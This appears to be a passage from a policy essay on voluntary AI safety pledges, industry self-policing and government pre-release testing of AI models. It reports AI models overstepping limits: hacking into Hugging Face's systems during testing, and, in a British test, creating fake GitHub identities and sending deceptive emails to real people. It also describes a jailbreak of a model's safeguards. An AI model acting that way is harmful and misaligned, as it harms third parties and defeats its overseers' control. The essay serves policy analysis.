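The frameworks that companies promised in Seoul are more specific than the White House commitments, but some of their limits depend on what competitors do. OpenAI added such a condition to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

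The company attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the new framework came out.

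The clause makes a developer's safeguards conditional on a rival's, like the two-sided pledges modelled by Han and colleagues. This is sensible in an assurance game. Such a clause may even discourage a rival from cutting its safeguards, if the rival would rather not race against a competitor that has cut its own.

But if every developer adopted OpenAI's clause, the least careful company at the frontier would set the standard for all the others, which would only need to be somewhat more careful. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent that, and how well it works depends on the danger. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second model with equally weak safeguards may not add much risk. That reasoning is weaker when the danger is a model escaping its developer's control. If each of two models has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing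 a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent.

OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject recommendations on how to deploy new capabilities safely, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Executives worried about losing a lead would therefore decide whether a rival's release justified weaker safeguards. In the race experiment described earlier, a rival's unsafe move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice by a player.

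In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced a division between what the company will do alone and what it thinks every developer should do. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the policy starts with measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. For example, a developer whose model reaches certain capability thresholds should give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic commits to promoting these measures, but not to following them unconditionally by itself.

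Other commitments apply whatever competitors do. For example, Anthropic will keep at least the protections of ASL-3, one of the safety levels it defines, when its models reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, took effect in July. It still opens with recommendations for the industry and has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

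GovAI points out that Anthropic had presented some of these industry-wide recommendations as promises about its own conduct in earlier versions of the policy. This is probably the clearest case so far of a leading developer withdrawing unconditional safety promises. The withdrawal can also be defended on the grounds that if a company would abandon an expensive precaution once its rivals pulled ahead, it doesn't help the public by claiming otherwise. Governments that know which precautions depend on everyone taking them can also tell where a law would help most.

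### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that during internal testing its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic, Google and Meta then disclosed similarSincidents (Common Dreams, *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*, 2026). On September 29, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies met at the White House, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord covers existing systems, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general.

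The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump signed as well. The text fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Every company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four "layers of controls and audits":

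1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
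4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

If a model under test gets onto the internet and starts probing another company's servers, the first layer of controls should detect it. If they don't, the internal team should find out why and repair them, and the outside auditor should notice if the team fails to. The board committee should hear about the failure from both the team and the auditor and insist on a remedy. The design is sensible because each layer exists partly to catch the failures of the one before.

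The signatories agreed to "empower" the internal team, a verb that Wang and colleagues found difficult to score in the 2023 commitments. The team's effect depends largely on whether executives listen to it. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A team with real authority and a direct line to the board might have made those warnings harder to dismiss.

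The Accord has no penalties. It does not name an auditor or set a common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose who assesses it and how. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them or send them to the government. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the layers do not include a level of risk at which a company must stop training a model or hold back its release.

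When a reporter asked whether the agreement was binding in any way, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding." He also compared the document to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", Basu reports. A moral obligation can restrain a company if the company would lose staff, customers or the president's goodwill by breaking it. But that can happen only if someone outside the company learns of the breach, and the Accord does little to ensure this.

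The same secrecy limits how much the Accord can reduce race pressure. Rivals can see that a company has signed, but signing requires almost no sacrifice, so they learn little from it about how careful the company will be. The companies agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices, and they may learn more about each other there. Some might feel less need to hurry if each could see that the others' controls were sound, but the Accord doesn't require them to share audit results at these meetings.

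The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways, judged by the recommendations of Wang and colleagues. It is shorter and more concrete, since one can establish whether a company has an auditor or a board committee, unlike whether it has advanced the cause of privacy. It also comes closer to fitting the companies it covers, because it has six signatories. It does no better on public verification, which Wang and colleagues considered the main flaw of the earlier pledges.

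### Carrying out the Accord

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and answers to the president and the White House chief of staff. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, an undersecretary of defense and the head of the government's personnel office. Trump linked the task force to the Accord, but nothing released at the time gave it a role in enforcing the pledge, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

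The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the task force is also due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, which would be the beginning of February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has said that the group will examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. Clayton pointed to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry, as a possible precedent, although financial regulators can also punish banks.

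On December 3, members of the task force met representatives of the signatories and set the first deadlines. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took xAI's place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it plans to put its internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have had an independent board committee meet to review their compliance.

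Outsiders can check whether each company has hired an auditor by December 31, but the quality of the auditors' work will be much harder to judge. The companies are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have no agreed standards to apply. The announcement also leaves unclear whether all six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each will have its own. A company that writes its own could pass its audit by setting them low.

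Unlike the 2023 commitments, the Accord has a task force that calls the companies back and asks them to take particular steps by set dates. The task force has not announced what it will do if a company misses a deadline.

### What pledges can do, and where they fail

Speed is the most obvious advantage of a pledge. The six companies signed the Accord less than three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Members of Congress have introduced bills to make safeguards mandatory, but Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, so for now the realistic alternative to a pledge at the federal level may be no agreement.

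Pledges also make use of what the companies know. Developers understand their own systems better than any legislature does, and they can revise a control within weeks when a new kind of failure appears. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed this flexibility in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. It also counted the companies' freedom to choose their auditors as a strength because it avoids the delays of government licensing. But an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and the Accord does not require companies to show the audit to anyone outside.

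A pledge can also serve as a basis for a law by establishing what responsible companies already do. The signatories of the Accord acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Even without new legislation, as the Cato Institute points out, judges might come to treat the practices in the Accord as the industry standard. This would take time and probably lawsuits, but a developer that ignored the practices could then find it harder to defend itself after an accident, whether or not it had signed.

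A pledge can also become a reason not to legislate. After the signing, Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, has called for voluntary commitments while colleagues propose binding rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can create the impression of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

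The main objection to the pledges is that they lack enforcement, which matters more as competition intensifies. In the prisoner's dilemma at the beginning, a developer gained 1 by rushing, whatever its rival did. Suppose a developer that breaks a pledge loses 1.5 as staff and customers leave. Being careful is then the better choice, so the pledge holds. Now suppose a breakthrough is near and the payoff for rushing alone rises from 4 to 6. A developer with a careful rival then gains 3 by rushing, twice what it loses by breaking the pledge.

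The real-world evidence is limited but consistent with this account. Companies kept the 2023 promises best where doing so was also good business, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements in response to a less careful rival, and Anthropic has made some of its former promises depend on the rest of the industry. This doesn't prove that a company would break the Accord under pressure, but it suggests that promises that require a company to give up its lead need more than moral force behind them.

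Some enforcement may be possible. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and the Cato Institute notes the argument that it could punish a developer that broke a public pledge. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the task force. But a case would have to show that a company's controls were not "robust", a word that the signatories left undefined. Cato also worries that officials could use the Accord to justify whatever punishment they liked, including export controls that amount to a ban on selling a model, because it does not limit what the government may do to a company that falls short. A company might then take more care to stay in favour with the White House than to improve its controls.

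Pledges also cover only those who choose to make them. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments. A laboratory founded next year would also have no obligations under the Accord. Smaller companies had no say in practices that courts might later apply to them.

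In November 2026, Canada, France and four other countries joined ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, in a broader pledge called the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down when they go wrong. It is unclear how anyone would enforce this. Google and Meta, which had signed the Accord, did not join, and neither did the governments of the United States and China.

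## Industry self-policing in nuclear power and chemicals

After signing the Accord, President Trump said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other" (Sanger 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). American nuclear utilities have policed each other's safety since 1979, and chemical companies started their own scheme ten years later. The nuclear scheme is widely admired. The chemical scheme did little or nothing to reduce its members' pollution, though it may have prevented some accidents.

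### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, threatening public confidence in every other American reactor. The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A panel set up by President Carter had recommended such a body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

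INPO belongs to the companies it inspects, and utility executives sit on its board. It sends inspectors to each plant, then gives the operator a report card and recommendations. Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, credits INPO's success partly to these inspectors, who are experienced plant operators and know where problems are likely to be.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the system. INPO rates every plant and keeps the ratings from the public. Its president reveals them to the utilities' chief executives at a private annual meeting, so an executive with a badly run plant has to sit among peers who know about it.

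Those peers have money at stake. As the commentator Aashish Reddy explains, the federal Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor operator to pay an extra insurance premium after a major accident at any plant. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a company must also belong to INPO to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and INPO's inspections affect the price.

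The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can fine an operator or close a plant, backs up INPO's oversight. By 2000, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*).

Much of what INPO asks for also saves money. An INPO executive told E&E News that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). The same article describes 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

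Still, nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement INPO caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that in concentrated industries, almost every company tends to join such a scheme at the same time, which leaves almost no outsiders to compare the members with. INPO's effect is also hard to separate from the NRC's.

### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania became a test of these arrangements in the late 1980s. In December 1985, INPO concluded that the plant's performance was still declining. Three Mile Island Alert, a watchdog group, reports that INPO listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how staff did their jobs. The following month, INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the chairman of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant, in a letter that its standards were "unacceptably low". In June 1986, the NRC fined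 the company $200,000 for repeated operator errors and also sent the chairman a warning.

Neither warning was enough, and on March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Acting on a tip, it had found that operators had been sleeping on the night shift for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. On at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once, the newspaper later reported in *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

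INPO had identified the problem about fifteen months before the shutdown, but neither pressure from peers nor the NRC's fine had fixed it.

INPO's criticism had more influence once the plant was closed. Pate sent the company another letter on January 11, 1988, about its "serious performance problems". The company's president, John Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC on January 29, adding that the company believed it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin 1988). Austin resigned five days later, after INPO's view that Peach Bottom was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" had become public, according to Three Mile Island Alert. In April the company produced a full plan for reorganising its management, which the NRC attributed to "considerable prodding" by itself and other outsiders. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989. The shutdown had cost the company about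 $250 million.

Rees calls the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and the Peach Bottom case fits that description. INPO made much the same complaint in 1986 and in 1988. The complaint had little visible effect in 1986, while the plant was running, and far more in 1988, when the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen it.

INPO's secrecy probably makes operators more candid with its inspectors, but it prevents outsiders from judging the inspections. Greenpeace has criticised INPO for having "no public transparency" and for failing to prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in 2002.

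### What chemical companies promised

The chemical industry also acted after a disaster. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox cite industry polls in which favourable opinion of American chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish one company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation.

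In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed procedures but set no limits on pollution. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox observe that a company could comply by using less office paper.

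Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

### Members' pollution compared with non-members'

Unlike INPO, Responsible Care had many non-members in its industry, so researchers could compare them with members. King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which larger plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 were members by 1996.

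They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

Members were dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business. They also improved more slowly, after King and Lenox adjusted for size and several other characteristics. When King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and neither test showed a benefit from membership. The second test better separates the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins, but it depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

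The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1989, though, non-members' pace of improvement increased while members' did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members might have reported their emissions more fully at the start.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to address the problem that companies choose whether to join. Suppose Dow Chemical joins because of local pressure on its plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant is then in the programme too, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. The economists could use such differences between a company's plants to estimate the effect of membership itself, provided improvements at one plant did not spread to the others.

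Their final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership cancelled roughly four years of progress. In an earlier draft with fewer plants, they found no average effect on pollution per employee in most tests and a rise of 7 to 9 per cent in several. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution.

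In separate work, the same economists found better results for accidents than for pollution. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 per cent, though a second method gave a much smaller fall of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks a company's own equipment and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, the programme worked where members already had a strong interest in doing better.

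### What outside certification added

In 2002, the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that members would have to hire accredited outside auditors. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. According to a 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but did not hold it to any level of emissions.

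The draft predicted that certification would help, but the version published in 2019, which followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Both studies could have missed small benefits. By 2002 the law also covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988, so non-members had to do many of the same things.

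These results matter for the Accord, whose external auditors are likewise supposed to assess a company's controls. An AI developer could pass such an audit with well-documented procedures even if its models kept breaking into other systems. The minimum standards due in January would be more useful if they set limits on outcomes, such as how often a model escapes its test environment.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

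The table compares the two older schemes with frontier AI under the Accord.

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to others of one company's accident | Lost reputation and a shared bill | Lost reputation | Lost reputation |
| Inspectors | Staff from other operators and INPO | None required until 2005, then hired auditors | Auditors chosen by each company |
| Consequences of poor safety | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, a report to the NRC | Expulsion, in theory | None specified |
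| Regulator in reserve | Can close a plant | Enforces pollution law, not the codes | No federal licensing of models |
| Competition between members | Limited | Strong | Intense |

Companies in both industries shared a reputation with their peers, so shared reputation does not explain why the nuclear scheme did better. It gives companies a reason to set up a scheme but does not solve the collective action problem. Nuclear operators had a further reason to check on each other because of the shared accident bill and the link to insurance.

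In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), Bhardwaj describes AI companies as "hostages of one another" and recommends that they learn from the nuclear industry. But he also says a reckless company may compel its rivals to follow. A utility gained nothing by letting its operators sleep on the job as Peach Bottom's did, whereas an AI developer may catch up with a rival by copying its shortcuts.

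This difference in competition is probably the most serious obstacle to an INPO for AI. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that regulation had reduced economic competition between nuclear operators. INPO's record is therefore weak evidence of whether self-policing can survive a race. The nuclear industry may soon offer a better test, because new companies are now competing to build small reactors. According to Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups*, only one of nine such startups had joined INPO by April 2026, although every existing operator belongs. A former NRC official said that these companies question anything that does not contribute directly to profit.

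Peer inspection would also be harder. David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, expects few AI companies to lend out key employees or risk leaks of their intellectual property. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), he proposes that a new body hire its own engineers at competitive salaries. Amodei has called for embedded evaluators, which Victor considers similar to INPO's inspectors but not independent enough.

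A handful of developers control most of the frontier, which is an advantage for self-policing. Victor suggests starting with those in the United States and expanding later. Most of them already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but Lawfare notes that xAI does not, and that the forum lacks compulsory membership, legal authority and government oversight.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Taha reports in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* that it is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA makes binding rules under government supervision, so an AI version would need a law behind it to have the same power. Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller developer Cohere, accuses the leading companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.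 The nuclear operators in INPO had less reason to use safety rules against one another, because they hardly competed. Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose.

Government could impose the missing penalties, but Victor thinks it has lost the ability to threaten AI companies credibly, whoever is president. At Peach Bottom, the threat was credible because the NRC could keep the plant closed until the company changed its management.

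Outsiders would also need a way to tell whether an AI scheme was working. Researchers could expose the weakness of Responsible Care because the law required members and non-members to report the same kinds of emissions every year. Frontier developers publish no comparable figures on how often their models escape controls or cause harm.

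## Government testing of AI models before release

People outside an AI company, including its rivals, mostly rely on the company to tell them how dangerous a new model is. Pre-release testing lets a government body examine the model before the public can use it. The United States and Britain both run such tests with developers' consent. The American programme grew quickly in 2026. That same year, the US government fought Anthropic, one of the programme's first participants, in court, and temporarily forced the company to withdraw a newly released model.

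### How the tests work

The evaluators mainly want to know how much a model could help someone attack computer systems or make biological or chemical weapons. The public version is a poor guide to this because it has safeguards. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests and add classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block harmful requests or answers. If a model refuses to write an attack program, the evaluators still don't know whether it could write one, and a criminal who finds a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, might find out before they do.

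NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says in its announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently give evaluators a version of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators can also leave the safeguards on and try to defeat them. Testing without safeguards shows how much harm a model could do at worst, and attacking the safeguards shows how hard it would be to cause that harm. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. A capability test of Mythos 5 therefore largely shows what a thoroughly jailbroken Fable 5 could do.

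Evaluators need questions that the models have not seen in training. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions, developed with CAISI, about chemistry knowledge that people could use for good or harm. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that governments should have their own tests because models learn the widely distributed ones (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They got roughly half the answers right, and the best got about 67 per cent. They also answered most of the questions that they had recognised as open to misuse.

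Specialists from other parts of the government can take part in CAISI's evaluations, sometimes in classified facilities. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. CAISI also shares information with the developer, which alone decides whether to use it to improve the product, and whether and when to release the model.

### From two American agreements to five

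CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. MeriTalk reports that it announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, criticised regulation "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the testing stayed much the same.

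CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. The government can now see more of what developers are building, but the number of evaluations does not show how long evaluators had with each model, what they found, or how often a developer changed anything as a result.

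The programme also depends on the goodwill of whoever is in power, because Congress has not given CAISI a permanent basis in law. In spring 2026 the administration pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI and had given up Anthropic shares to take the job, but White House officials were reportedly worried about his connection to Anthropic. By October the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

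### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models with their developers' agreement and cannot block a release. It often tests the same models as CAISI. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the institute, the US government, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

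Testing a model without its safeguards can cause harm. In July 2026 the British institute gave Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off important cybersecurity classifiers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute traced the actions to a few connected behaviours but could not fully explain why the models had turned from the test environment to real targets. It is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring.

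The institute published what had happened and which models were involved. This gave rivals and customers information they could not get from CAISI's count of evaluations alone.

### The executive order of June 2026

According to news reports in early May, the Trump administration was considering a mandatory review of new AI models because of Anthropic's model Mythos. Experts told CNN that Mythos could exploit security flaws at an unprecedented pace, and Anthropic had at first given it only to a group of partners.

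The administration chose a voluntary review instead. President Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, objecting to "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. He signed an order on June 2. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the May draft as nearly identical to the signed version, while *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) describes it as broader. At some point in the drafting, the period for government review fell from 90 days to 30.

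The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The government measures a model's ability to attack computer systems, using a classified test. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
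2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, not before public release as news reports often say, so the public may wait considerably longer. The order also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, and it rules out using its testing provisions to create any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

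The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called this a voluntary framework with mandatory implications, and noted that the final decision on which models to cover belongs to the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Arguments for that choice are that the NSA has long experience of cyberattacks and that a secret test is harder to train for. But in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that government-funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the evaluations, and that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

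The threshold also concerns only cyberattacks, so a model would not meet it by being able to help make a pathogen or by resisting its developer's control. CAISI's agreements are broader, at least in that they also cover biological and chemical weapons.

### Fable 5 is tested, released and withdrawn

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. On June 12, the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

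The government issued its directive after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model tried in the company's own tests could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also complained that the directive gave no specific details of the danger.

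Officials believed the jailbreak unlocked Mythos's abilities, according to Gold (2026) in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. If it did, the government's position was reasonable. Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for general use, and only the safeguards separated it from a product open to anyone. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users could easily bypass those safeguards, the risk might be large enough to prompt intervention in any other technology.

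Anthropic then worked with the government to train a better classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. On June 30 the government lifted the controls.

This is the best-documented case of government testers helping to change an AI product, but it is not a clear success for pre-release testing. A private company found the weakness no more than three days after launch, and Anthropic changed a classifier rather than the underlying model. If CAISI thought highly of the old safeguards too, the case for withdrawing the model looks weaker, though strong safeguards can still have a gap worth closing. US government testers had also examined the safeguards before launch, but that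 did not protect Anthropic from another part of the same government.

Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models. The company itself promised government testers earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to assist them and computing power for their research. This help will probably improve the tests, but it also makes the testers more dependent on the company whose models they are testing.

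OpenAI faced a similar intervention in the same month, when it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request before the full release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted a predictable process to replace these improvised interventions. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a fair and transparent procedure for doing so.

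### A framework that nobody outside can read

Meta was the most prominent American developer without a testing agreement. Hale (2026) reports in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that the White House urged Meta in late June to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did. Meta attended a White House meeting on August 4 where, according to Nolan, the companies present agreed to the framework that the June order had called for. It is unclear whether Meta has signed a separate agreement with CAISI.

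Officials had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Most of what is known comes from people who spoke to reporters. The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. Nolan's source said that it does not clearly define either of those two conditions. Developers are to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and officials from several agencies will review them. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment where even the developer's employees would have limited access.

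Smaller developers did not take part in the discussions. They and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, worry about regulatory capture, in which a few dominant companies shape the rules for their own benefit. The framework seems to exclude open-weight models, which may put their makers at a disadvantage if customers come to prefer models that the government has reviewed. Some of these companies do not know whether they would be allowed to submit a model. The exclusion would also apply to the open-weight Chinese models that most worry the U.S. government.

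Critics who disagree about how much regulation AI needs have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes such rules, called the framework "de facto licensing". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to take over, and is co-sponsoring a bill that is part of a wider effort in Congress to put oversight of frontier models into law.

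On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not published the framework, and there is no sign that it has done so since. As of early December 2026, testing remains voluntary. CNA's account of the deadlines the administration set for the Accord's signatories on December 3 does not mention government testing.

### Effects on race pressure

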